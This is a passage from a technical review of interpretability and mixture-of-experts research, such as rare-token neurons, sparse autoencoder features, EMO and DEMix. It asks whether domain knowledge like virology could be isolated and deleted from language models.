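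Liu, Wang and Li also concluded that the influential neurons tend to activate together. They report an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between these neurons' activations, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. However, the correlations in their appendix are much smaller, ranging across five models from 0.004 to 0.052 within the rare-token groups and from −0.007 to 0.017 among random neurons. In GPT-2 Large, the neurons that raise the probability of rare tokens were less correlated with one another than random neurons were.

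Cosine similarity and correlation can differ because cosine similarity is high for any two steadily active neurons, while correlation is high only if their activity rises and falls together. In another test, the rare-token neurons' activity varied in slightly fewer independent directions than that of random neurons (0.49 against 0.56 of the maximum). These results support weak coordination at most.

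### Clustered or spread out?

Two follow-ups tested whether the rare-token neurons form clusters. They linked neurons whose activity was related and computed a modularity score, which is higher when neurons form groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, found no more clustering than among random neurons. The rare-token neurons scored 0.03–0.05 in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, compared with 0.04 for random neurons, and 0.07–0.11 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.09.

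*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) reached the same conclusion, but its numbers support it less well. The rare-token neurons scored higher on clustering than random neurons in all five models (0.27–0.39 against 0.15–0.19). The paper calls the pattern inconsistent because only one difference was statistically significant. But if clustering were no stronger than chance and the models were independent, all five differences would point this way only about 3% of the time. The models aren't fully independent, since three are Pythia models trained on the same text. The paper's text and table also give different sizes for two of these models.

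Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. *No Clustering, No Routing* linked neurons by correlation, while *Distributed Specialization* used mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships. *Distributed Specialization* also defined rare tokens more narrowly, as the bottom 15% after removing the very rarest, which behaved erratically.

Clustering matters less for deletion than these papers' contrast between "modular" and "distributed" networks suggests. The neurons in a feed-forward layer have no meaningful order, so a developer can switch off a scattered set as easily as a block. It matters more whether other functions use the same neurons. Both follow-ups found that the plateau appears for rare tokens but not for common ones. This compares the shapes of two rankings and doesn't measure how much worse the model predicts common tokens when the rare-token neurons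 are off.

Rare tokens don't seem to reach these neurons through dedicated attention heads either. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, ablating the most influential single head lowered the neurons' activity by about 8%, compared with about 7% for a random head. Ablating all the heads in a layer lowered it by more than 40%.

Even if a few neurons do specialize in rare tokens, ablating them would be a poor way to remove a model's knowledge of virology. They handle unusual vocabulary from any subject, so ablating them would probably also make the model worse at botany, place names and old poetry. Much virology text would be unaffected because it consists of common tokens.

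### Circuits that only look specialized

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that apparent specialization for rare tokens can be an artefact of the circuit search. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, plus a control sample that followed the tokens' natural frequencies. They then searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, running three searches for each combination of model and token sample, which gave 75 circuits.

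The circuits for different bands looked different, and those for rarer tokens were larger. But connections found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits that worked equally well. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". Their method did detect real differences in small transformers they had trained to follow two separate rules.

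This doesn't rule out rare-token neurons, since Makou and colleagues compared connections between whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks and did not look inside them. Copying a token also doesn't require knowing what it means. But the result suggests that finding a distinctive circuit for virology isn't enough to prove a separate mechanism. The circuit would also have to fail on general biology.

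### Rare languages as a test case

A language with little training text resembles a rare subject more than a rare token does, because it has its own vocabulary, grammar and documents. In *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied such languages in two mixture-of-experts models. One, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 in total. For each language, they listed the experts that the router chose most often on mathematics problems. To measure the overlap between two languages, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one.

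Zheng and colleagues describe the experts of common and rare languages as nearly disjoint, but the overlaps for lists of 128 experts are less extreme. The last column converts each overlap into a number of shared experts:

| Comparison | Overlap | Shared experts, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| One language, two halves of its data | 0.95 | 125 |
| Spanish and French | 0.741 | 109 |
| Two low-resource languages, average | 0.297 | 59 |
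| English and Chinese | 0.243 | 50 |
| High- and low-resource language, average | 0.181 | 39 |
| Random lists | 0.011 | 3 |

A rare language shares about 30% of its most-used experts with a common one, far more than expected by chance. English and Chinese, both common, share only slightly more, so much of the separation probably reflects how different the languages are rather than how rare they are. The low-resource languages share more experts with one another than with common languages, much as virology and football share a neuron.

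An ablation test supports this reading. Zheng and colleagues selected 128 experts for Bengali, fine-tuned them on Bengali text and then removed them. They measured the accuracy of answers to questions about short passages (F1, out of 100):

| Language | With the Bengali experts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 54.2 | 1.0 |
| Telugu | 60.4 | 7.8 |
| Korean | 47.8 | 12.5 |
| Arabic | 49.2 | 26.8 |
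| Russian | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| English | 24.0 | 24.6 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that other languages declined only moderately, which is true of several but not of Telugu or Korean. Some damage was to be expected, since their method deliberately includes some middle-layer experts that all languages use. But English lost nothing, so a test in English alone would have missed the damage.

The overlap also varies with depth. In the Qwen model, the average overlap between English and the other languages was 0.32 in the early layers, 0.38 in the middle and 0.14 in the late ones. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as language-specific processing of input and output, with more shared processing in between, though they note that another study didn't find the pattern in every family of models. English virology papers and English biology textbooks share a language, so they lack the differences that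 separate languages in the early and late layers. Virology is therefore probably less likely than a language to get capacity of its own.

### How common must a concept be to get its own feature?

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that the less often a concept occurs, the larger a dictionary generally must be to include a feature for it.

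In Michaud, Gorton and McGrath's model, if every concept is either present or absent, a dictionary with room for *N* features lowers its loss most by covering the *N* most frequent concepts. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the *N*-th most common concept is roughly proportional to 1/*N*, so a dictionary must be about ten times larger to reach concepts a tenth as common. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that only 12 million of the features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were ever active. If the constant of proportionality is about 1, this dictionary would reach concepts that occur about once in 12 million tokens.

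A subject that makes up one token in 400 is 30,000 times more common than that threshold, so the dictionary should have many features for it. A laboratory technique that appears once in a billion tokens is about 80 times too rare to get a feature. It would still occur 15,000 times in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which might be often enough for the model to learn it. A dictionary could therefore find virology in general but miss the narrow details that make it hazardous, and a developer who removed only the features in the dictionary might leave those details in the model.

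Very common concepts can make this problem worse. Some features have several dimensions, such as a position on a circle, and an autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by using more and more directions to cover such a feature. In one of Michaud, Gorton and McGrath's simulations, an autoencoder with room for 100 million features found only 3 million because one common feature used most of the remaining directions. For some feature shapes in their simulations, extra directions soon stopped lowering the loss, and they don't know whether the problem occurs in real models.

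A concept can have its own feature without having its own neurons. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the features in their smallest dictionary had no neuron in the preceding layers whose activity had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's.

A single feature may also serve both hazardous and benign uses. One feature responded to errors in Python, C and Scheme code, including array overflows and writes to invalid memory addresses, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Setting it very high made the model report an error in correct code, and setting it strongly negative made the model respond to buggy code as if it had no bug. Repairing and exploiting bugs both depend on recognizing them, so removing this feature would probably impair both.

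### Where rare facts are stored

Research on single facts usually starts from the view that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories, which *No Clustering, No Routing* cites from earlier work. In this view, a neuron's input weights detect a pattern, such as a person's name, and its output weights add information that makes a related word more likely. The claim is about the type of layer that stores facts, and it allows each fact to use many neurons and each neuron to serve many facts.

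Capacity estimates make it likely that many facts share each neuron. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. If it stores 1 bit per parameter, the lower of Allen-Zhu and Li's estimates, and each fact takes 50 bits, which is a guess, it could hold 160 million facts, or about 350 per neuron. Even if the model used only a tenth of this capacity, it would hold about 35 facts per neuron, so most facts, hazardous or not, couldn't have a neuron of their own.

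Memorized text may be easier to locate in a model when it is common. In the two-layer transformer that Wang and colleagues studied, particular attention heads specialized in memorizing token sequences, but those sequences were frequent in ordinary text, unlike a passage from a single virology paper. Morris and colleagues measured how much a whole model can memorize, which doesn't show where it stores any particular passage.

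How often each fact is repeated may matter more than how much of the training text its subject takes up. Two subjects could each make up one token in 400, one with a few findings that thousands of pages repeat and the other with millions of findings that appear once or twice. The network would probably learn the first subject's findings well and few of the second's. If a hazardous finding appears in only a handful of papers, the model may never learn it reliably, leaving nothing to delete. A finding repeated often enough for the model to learn, but not often enough to get neurons of its own, is harder for a developer to delete because it will probably share neurons with many unrelated facts.

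## Do the experts in mixture-of-experts models divide the work by domain?

Mixture-of-experts models seem the most likely to have capacity devoted to particular subjects, because each token uses only a few experts in every layer. But nothing in the design assigns subjects to experts. The router learns from the same next-token loss as the rest of the network, plus a penalty that evens out the experts' workloads.

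### What happens in one layer

Each expert is a small feed-forward block. The layer processes a token with vector *h* in four steps:

1. The router, a matrix *R* with one row per expert, multiplies the vector and produces one score per expert, *g* = *Rh*.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: *p_i* = e^(*g_i*) / Σ e^(*g_j*).
3. The layer picks the *k* experts with the highest probabilities.
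4. It multiplies the output of each chosen expert by that expert's probability and adds the results.

With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If *k* is 2, the output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. Some models rescale these weights, and some add shared experts that process every token. OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has 32 per layer and uses 4. The model selects experts separately for each token in each layer, so "the" and "virus" in one sentence may go to different experts.

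Left to itself, the router tends to settle on a few favourites. An expert that is slightly better early in training receives more tokens, learns more from them and pulls further ahead. Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing loss. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, use a common form,

*L* = *n* Σ *f_i q_i*,

where *n* is the number of experts the router can choose from, *f_i* is the share of routed tokens that expert *i* receives and *q_i* is its average probability. The loss is 1 if all experts do equal work and *n* if one expert does everything.

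An even load doesn't show what each expert does. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Routing in Gradient Space* that a router that picked experts at random would balance the load perfectly. In their experiments on mixtures of text-classification tasks, balancing losses evened out the load but barely changed how much of each expert's training signal came from a single task.

### Why balancing over a few documents scatters them

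Developers split each training batch among many processors, so each may hold only a few documents. In many implementations, each processor computes the load-balancing loss for its own documents. Suppose a layer has four experts, one processor holds a health article and another holds a football report. The table compares two ways of routing these documents.

| Routing | Loss computed for each document, then averaged | Loss computed over both documents |
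|---|---|---|
| Health uses experts 1 and 2 equally, football uses 3 and 4 equally | 2 | 1 |
| Each document uses all four experts equally | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, half of each document's tokens go to one expert and half to another, so the loss for one document is 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2. Over both documents together, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and the loss is 1. The local loss therefore pushes the router to spread the health article over all four experts, while the global loss is the same for both arrangements.

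Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) derive a related result in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They write each token's vector as *h_i* = *μ* + *ξ_i*, where *μ* is what all tokens in the batch share and *ξ_i* is what distinguishes one token from another. To minimize a simplified balancing loss, the router has to give *μ* nearly the same score for every expert. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the choice of experts, so the router in effect ignores *μ*. If a batch holds a single health article, *μ* presumably includes whatever marks the text as about health.

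They suggest this may explain a result in *Demons in the Detail* (2025), where a model trained with balancing over small batches used the same experts for every topic. But their proof assumes small scores, and they did not pretrain models to test it. Their evidence from finished models is mixed. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, token vectors grow more alike in later layers, and the router gives little weight to what they share. Trinity-Mini, trained without such a loss, does not show this pattern. However, its developers also used a different optimizer, and its token vectors did not grow more alike with depth.

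### The same experts for nine subjects

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested directly whether models use different experts for different subjects. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, such as mathematics, law and business, and biology and medicine, and gave the questions to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities and listed the *k* experts with the highest averages. They then measured the overlap between two domains' lists the same way Zheng and colleagues did for languages.

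The average overlap was 0.87 in all three models. For lists of eight experts, this means two domains typically shared seven or eight, whereas two random lists from OLMoE's 64 experts would share one on average. The lowest overlap was 0.53, in the Qwen model. English and Chinese overlapped by only 0.24 in the same model, but that figure comes from longer lists of 128 experts drawn from all layers.

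Wang, Xu and colleagues call the experts that rank near the top in almost every domain a "standing committee". In the layers they list, a committee has two to five members and receives 30% to 70% of the routing weight. Common words such as "the" and "in", and question words such as "which" and "suppose", go to committee members in every domain, while chemical symbols and financial jargon go to many different experts depending on context.

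To test whether the committee matters, they suppressed its members in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle one and 3% for a late one, and the model often gave no answer. They acknowledge that they did not compare this with suppressing other equally busy experts. The result shows that the model depends on these experts, but a model would also depend on a busy expert that had nothing to do with grammar.

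The method makes a high overlap likely because multiple-choice questions are short and Wang, Xu and colleagues normally recorded the router's probabilities only at the last token. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever their subject, for example with a request for the answer, so the last token may reflect the question's format more than its domain. The researchers also cite supplementary evidence from C4, a corpus of web pages, which is less open to this objection.

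Their procedure also hints at domain structure. Before looking for a committee, they checked that the probabilities for questions in one domain were more similar to each other than to those for questions in other domains, and kept only the domains that passed. The full set of probabilities can therefore carry information about the domain even though the top few experts are the same across domains. The audit could not have detected separate experts for virology, because it grouped virology with the rest of biology and medicine in a single domain.

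### Routers can only follow the token vectors

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the fact that the router is a linear map. The scores of two tokens differ by *R*(*h_i* − *h_j*), so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. Their first proposition makes this precise by restricting attention to the directions in which the vectors vary most. If Π projects onto those directions, then

‖*Rh_i* − *Rh_j*‖ ≤ ‖*R*Π‖ · ‖Π(*h_i* − *h_j*)‖ + ‖*R*(1 − Π)(*h_i* − *h_j*)‖.

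The first term is the distance between the two tokens along the chosen directions, multiplied by how strongly the router responds to those directions. The last term is small when the directions capture most of the variation.

The inequality guarantees that similar vectors get similar scores, but not the converse. A router that turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into 64 scores has to ignore at least 4,032 dimensions, so two very different tokens can go to the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found in five models that nearby vectors always received similar scores, while distant ones received either similar or different scores. Their proposition and measurements support only the claim that similarity of the vectors is sufficient for similar expert use, although they also call it necessary in their abstract.

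A router can therefore send virology and cell biology to different experts only if the token vectors already differ between the two subjects in a direction that affects the router's output. Routing may still influence specialization, because the training signal passes through the router and the experts to earlier layers, where a different routing rule could change the vectors.

The experts used tend to differ between broad domains. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared passages of ordinary web text with passages of mathematical text. Pairs from different collections tended to have less similar vectors than pairs from the same collection, and less similar vectors generally meant less similar use of experts. Context also affects which experts are used more strongly in later layers. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated mostly the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about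 everyday life or programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

At a finer scale, the pattern was harder to interpret. The researchers ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the work. The sets for different models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60%, no more than the sets for one model's solutions to different problems. The sets for one model's separate attempts at the same problem overlapped considerably more. A model's way of writing therefore affects the choice of experts at least as much as the problem does. But all the text was competition mathematics, so this experiment didn't test whether the models use different experts for mathematics and law.

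Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that short prompts can be misleading about how experts specialize. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated the same experts while the model was reading them. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss on such prompts by less than 10%. Once the model began writing its answer, the two texts used different experts, and removing the other 20 did serious damage. They suspect that the last layers prepare the same opening whatever the question, because this model's answers always begin in the same format. A model without this kind of structured reasoning did not show the same pattern.

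### Unrelated features in one expert

A layer has far more topics to handle than experts, so each expert must handle several. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, ask whether the topics that share an expert are related. They studied OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b with sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of directions described earlier:

1. For each expert, they estimated how much removing each feature would change the router's decision to choose that expert, and kept the 20 features with the largest effect.
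2. A language model described each feature in words, based on the text that activated it most.
3. They grouped the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features covered.

If each expert handled one coherent domain, all 20 of its features would fall into one cluster. If the features were assigned at random to 50 equally large clusters, they would cover 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6 clusters on average. The actual averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, about a third of the way from chance to complete coherence. One expert responded to both C preprocessor instructions and herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and electronic components.

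The expected value of 1 is too strict a standard for domain experts. With 50 clusters, a "medicine" expert could cover anatomy, diseases and drugs and still be coherent, and 32 experts can't cover 50 clusters with one each. The chance figure of 16.6, on the other hand, is too high. Real clusters differ in size, so random features would cover fewer of them, and the experts may be closer to random than they appear. Each expert's tokens also came from different parts of the Pile roughly in proportion to the size of those parts, which is more direct evidence against specialization by domain.

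Lasy and colleagues give two explanations for the mixing. The first is that the router can put unrelated features in one expert with little interference because they rarely occur together, as in the toy model of superposition. The second is that balancing the load over small batches scatters documents on one subject across experts. If the first explanation is right, deleting an expert to remove virology could damage unrelated subjects, as deleting shared neurons could.

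### Why other reports found domain-sensitive experts

According to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, the papers that introduced OLMoE and the larger DeepSeek-V3 both reported that text from different domains activated noticeably different sets of experts. Mixtral's developers found no obvious pattern by topic in which experts were activated, possibly because they built the experts from copies of an existing dense model.

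OLMoE is the most useful case because one model produced both kinds of result. Its developers found domain-sensitive experts, while Wang, Xu and colleagues, using a different measure, found an overlap of 0.87. Comparing how often each expert is active on two collections of text reveals differences among all 64 experts. Comparing the top eight shows only whether the most active experts change, and those are largely the ones that handle common words.

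An expert can also be much more active on one domain than on others without specializing in it. Suppose an expert processes 40% of the tokens in code and 10% of all other tokens, and code makes up a tenth of the text. The expert is four times as active on code, so it would look like a code expert in a chart of activity by domain. Yet only 4 of every 13 tokens it processes are code, and the other 9 could come from any other domain. Lasy and colleagues similarly argue that experts that respond mainly to one language, or whose removal stops a model from refusing requests, may also do other work.

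Differences in subject also have more chance to show over thousands of tokens than in MMLU questions, which mostly have fewer than 100 tokens, many of them common words or part of the question format. Wang, Bhagia and Min used 20 million web documents to compare how their own ordinary mixture-of-experts model used its experts across the 24 topics that Wettig and colleagues defined. The average use of experts still had a similarity above 0.6 for most pairs of topics, where 1 means identical proportions.

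Measurement and length therefore explain part of the disagreement, but they don't support the idea that each subject has its own expert. The reports of domain-sensitive experts are compatible with a few general experts handling most of the processing while the rest lean towards some subjects. DeepSeek-V3's developers also treated the heavy damage from removing the top experts as a sign of specialization, but removing a few general experts used for every subject would cause heavy damage too.

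### EMO: one pool of experts for each document

With EMO, Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to produce the missing division by domain during pretraining. Some earlier projects sorted the training text by subject in advance and gave each subject its own experts. EMO instead requires all the tokens in a document to choose from the same limited pool of experts. This needs no subject labels because the tokens of one document usually concern the same subject.

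In each layer, the router first computes its probabilities *p_t* for every token *t* in a document of *T* tokens. The pool is then the *d* experts with the highest average probability:

pool = the top *d* experts by (1/*T*) Σ *p_t*.

Every expert outside the pool gets probability zero, the probabilities inside it are rescaled to add up to 1, and the router sends each token to 8 experts in the pool. If the router gives certain experts slightly higher probabilities for a health article, the article will train only the experts in its pool, which makes them better suited to similar articles. The average includes later tokens in the document, which aren't available when a model is generating text. But the restriction applies only in training, so the router has to learn to identify the subject from the text so far. It apparently does this almost from the start of a document, since Wang, Bhagia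 and Min found that one group of experts handles the first token of every document and that most documents keep to a stable pattern from the second token onwards.

The size of the pool, *d*, controls how strict the rule is. With *d* = 8, every token in a document would use the same experts, and with *d* equal to the total number of experts, EMO would be an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. When *d* was fixed at 32, the model worked well only with about 32 experts, so Wang, Bhagia and Min drew a random *d* between 8 and the total for each document. This raised the MMLU score with all experts from 33.6% to 38.1%.

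They also computed the load-balancing loss over the documents on all processors together. Otherwise the loss pushed each document's tokens toward different experts while the pool kept them on the same ones, and training became unstable. Computed this way, the loss only requires that the documents use all the experts between them.

The main model has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, one of them shared. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on one trillion tokens from the OLMoE corpus and then on 50 billion more in a final stage. They also trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture on the same data.

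### Running the model on a fraction of its experts

Wang, Bhagia and Min tested a model by keeping only the experts a subject uses most and deleting the rest. To choose the experts for each of 16 MMLU subject groups, such as biology, law or physics, they ran example questions through the model and ranked the experts in each layer by average probability. A single example containing a few worked questions was enough to choose a good set.

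With 32 of the 128 experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on average, and with 16 it lost about 3. The ordinary model lost more than 10 points with 32 experts and about 15 with 16. These are weak models, so their margin over guessing is more informative than the raw score. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the ordinary model scored 42.4% with all its experts, so a loss of 10 points would remove more than half of its margin. EMO fell from 42.8% to 41.4% and kept about 92% of its margin. A more elaborate way of choosing experts improved the ordinary model's results for the larger sets, but its scores still fell steeply as the sets shrank.

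Wang, Bhagia and Min also took an ordinary model that had already seen its trillion tokens and applied the pool rule only in the last 50 billion. The table gives MMLU scores without any fine-tuning:

| Experts kept | EMO throughout training | Pool rule in the final stage only |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

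The late version is clearly worse with few experts. But after a stage that added just 5% to the amount of training text, it lost only 3.5 points when cut to 32 experts, much less than the ordinary model did. An ordinary model's experts seem fairly easy to reorganize by subject, at least while training continues at full scale.

The experts in the two models also respond to different things. Wang, Bhagia and Min took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents, grouped the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing and had an AI tool describe each cluster. The ordinary model's clusters included prepositions, proper names and definite articles. EMO's included health and wellness, news reporting, US politics, and film and music reviews. Ai2's *EMO* (2026), a shorter account from the institute that released the model, describes a health article whose tokens nearly all fall into EMO's health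 cluster. The ordinary model's most common cluster for the same article consists of possessives and definite articles.

In EMO, the similarity in expert use was below 0.4 for most pairs of topics, especially in later layers, though related topics were still more similar than unrelated ones. Early layers showed little division by topic in either model.

MMLU has an "other" category for subjects that fit nowhere else. On these questions, small sets of EMO's experts did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min left the category out of their averages because it isn't a specific subject. They see the poor result as evidence that EMO's abilities are localized, since a miscellaneous set of questions needs many different groups of experts. This is reasonable, but excluding the category means that the averages come from the cases that suit the method.

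### What the full model loses

Wang, Bhagia and Min say that EMO with all its experts matches the ordinary model. The scores are close, but the differences mostly favour the ordinary model:

| Test | Ordinary model | EMO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | −0.8 |
| Average of five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | +0.4 |
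| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 | −1.9 |

EMO's GSM8K score is about a seventh lower than the ordinary model's. In smaller versions of the experiment, which used 130 billion training tokens, EMO again did slightly better on MMLU and worse on the other four tests, so the drop in performance is probably real. The drop is small compared with the advantage of running the model on a quarter of its experts, but it is a reason for a developer who wants the best general model to prefer ordinary training.

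### Does ordinary training leave a domain signal unused?

The two models had the same architecture and were trained on the same text, and the only extra information EMO received was which tokens belonged to the same document. Web text therefore contains a signal about domains strong enough to divide the experts by subject, but ordinary training doesn't divide them this way. The ordinary objective may leave the signal unused, though this comparison doesn't establish that.

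That is only partly right, because ordinary models do represent what a text is about. Their vectors cluster by topic, which lowers the loss because the subject helps to predict the next word. But they don't use the subject to divide the work among experts. EMO's lower scores on most tests suggest that this may be because sharing experts between subjects lowers the loss slightly, as Lasy and colleagues' argument about interference predicts.

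Local load balancing can't be the whole explanation either. The ordinary model in this comparison seems to have used global balancing too, since Wang, Bhagia and Min list local balancing among the outdated OLMoE features they replaced. The ordinary model's experts still specialized in word types. Global balancing removed an obstacle to domain experts but evidently wasn't enough to produce them, and the pool rule actively encouraged them to form.

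Not every such rule works. ModuleFormer (2023) had the same goal and trained its router to make the choice of experts depend strongly on the token. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce it, it did no better than an ordinary model and got much worse with fewer than 40% of its experts. A router can satisfy a rule about single tokens by sending prepositions to one expert and names to another. EMO's rule applies to whole documents, almost all of which contain both. This difference may explain why EMO's experts specialized by subject and ModuleFormer's didn't, though no experiment has tested it on its own.

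### Sparse competition in image classifiers

An experiment with an image classifier supports part of this account. Rossigneux and Haroun divided one of its layers into groups of neurons and let only the most active group process each image. One training term penalized uncertain choices, which pushed each image towards one group, and another spread the images evenly over the groups. Neither term used the image labels, although the classifier itself learned from them.

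With four groups, the choice of group carried 0.65 nats of information about an image's class, out of a maximum of 1.39. The figure for an ordinary network was 0.04. Accuracy on 100 classes of photographs was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

The ablation results are less impressive. When Rossigneux and Haroun switched off a group in the second of three hidden layers, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on the classes that mostly used it and 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0. But the ordinary network, divided into groups in the same way, had a gap of 10.6. The difference was clear only in the third layer, where the gap was 18.2, compared with 6.8 for the ordinary network. So although the choice of group had become far more predictable from the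 class, the groups in the second layer were hardly more specialized in their effect than before.

They also trained a version with the same penalties in which all the groups stayed active. The groups again became associated with classes, but they didn't work well alone. Similarly, experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models can lean towards subjects without being able to handle them alone. In both kinds of network, units became usable on their own when training forced the network to rely on a few of them for each example.

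The parallel with text is limited because each photograph in this dataset has exactly one label, whereas a web page can mix medicine, law and statistics. The classifier also learned from labels that already separated dogs from vehicles. Rossigneux and Haroun leave language models to future work. Their experiment shows that combining competition with balance can create specialized groups with little downside, but it can't show that web text contains suitable groups. EMO is better evidence for that.

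### Keeping a subject's experts and deleting them

Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that a developer could switch off experts for biomedical knowledge where misuse is a risk, but they did not test this. Their experiments kept one subject's experts and deleted all the others. Testing the suggestion would mean deleting only one subject's experts and checking that the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest. Success in their experiments doesn't imply that this would work, because the remaining experts may hold some of that subject's knowledge.

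If each of 16 subjects needs 32 experts per layer, and a layer has only 128, each expert would serve four subjects on average, so deleting the 32 for biology would probably harm several other subjects. With 8 experts per subject, no two subjects would have to share, but EMO loses nearly 7 points on MMLU when it keeps that few.

Virology is a harder case than any of the 16. EMO gives related topics similar experts, so a virology paper would probably get much the same pool as a cell biology paper. The rule also chooses one pool for each whole document, so hazardous details in an otherwise ordinary biology paper would train the ordinary biology experts. Grouping by document may be enough to separate health from football, but it doesn't push the model to separate the dangerous part of a subject from the rest.

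## What does training on separate domains show about how separable they are?

Unlike EMO, an older line of work relies on domain labels. Developers divide the text into domains and train a different part of the network on each. Wang, Bhagia and Min object that such labels are ambiguous, hard to obtain and influenced by human judgement. But labels help in testing separability, because experimenters know exactly which text each part was trained on.

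A domain is separable in practice if a part trained on it alone passes three checks:

1. The part does as well on its domain as a model trained on everything.
2. Developers can remove it without harming other domains.
3. Developers can combine it with parts trained elsewhere into one working model.

If a part fails the first check, handling its domain probably requires something that can be learned only from other domains' text. Passing all three checks shows that a division is possible without serious drawbacks, but not that ordinary pretraining would produce one, because developers impose the division in these experiments.

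Most of the results below are perplexities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. A fall from 14 to 13 is a 0.07-nat drop in loss.

### DEMix: one expert for each source of text

In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every feed-forward block in a transformer with eight, one for each domain. Each document's domain label determines which block processes its tokens, so there is no router to train. All domains share the attention layers and the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens). The corpus contains about 74 billion words from eight sources: newswire, computer science papers, US court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news sites, Reddit and Amazon reviews.

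When text has no label, or could belong to several domains, the model mixes the experts. It weights them by Bayes' rule, so an expert that has predicted the text well so far gets more weight. The table shows average perplexity on the eight domains for the smallest and largest models. Size is the number of parameters each GPU holds, including one expert.

| Parameters | Joint training | Joint training, with the domain's name in the text | DEMix, one expert | DEMix, experts mixed |
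|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 19.9 | 19.2 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.6 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 13.4 |

DEMix clearly helps the small model. In the large one, it does no better than a jointly trained model that sees a token naming the domain. Separate experts therefore don't hurt average performance, but their advantage over joint training shrinks as the models get larger.

The results behind the average varied by domain. In the largest model, a single expert beat joint training on computer science papers (12.2 against 13.5) and reviews (12.6 against 14.0), but lost on web pages (14.6 against 13.8) and Reddit (30.6 against 28.4). Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues suggest that broad domains overlap with the others and gain more from shared parameters. Experts also tended to do better on another domain if it shared more word pairs with their own, but the correlation was modest (0.40).

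For the removal test, they switched off one expert at a time in the smallest model and compared the result with a model retrained with old books from Project Gutenberg in place of that expert's domain. The last column below is the rise in loss after removal divided by the rise after retraining. It would be 100% if the expert held everything the model had learned only from that domain's text.

| Domain | Expert on | Expert off | Retrained without the domain | Share of the learning removed |
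|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 91% |
| Reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 87% |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 74% |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 71% |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 137% |

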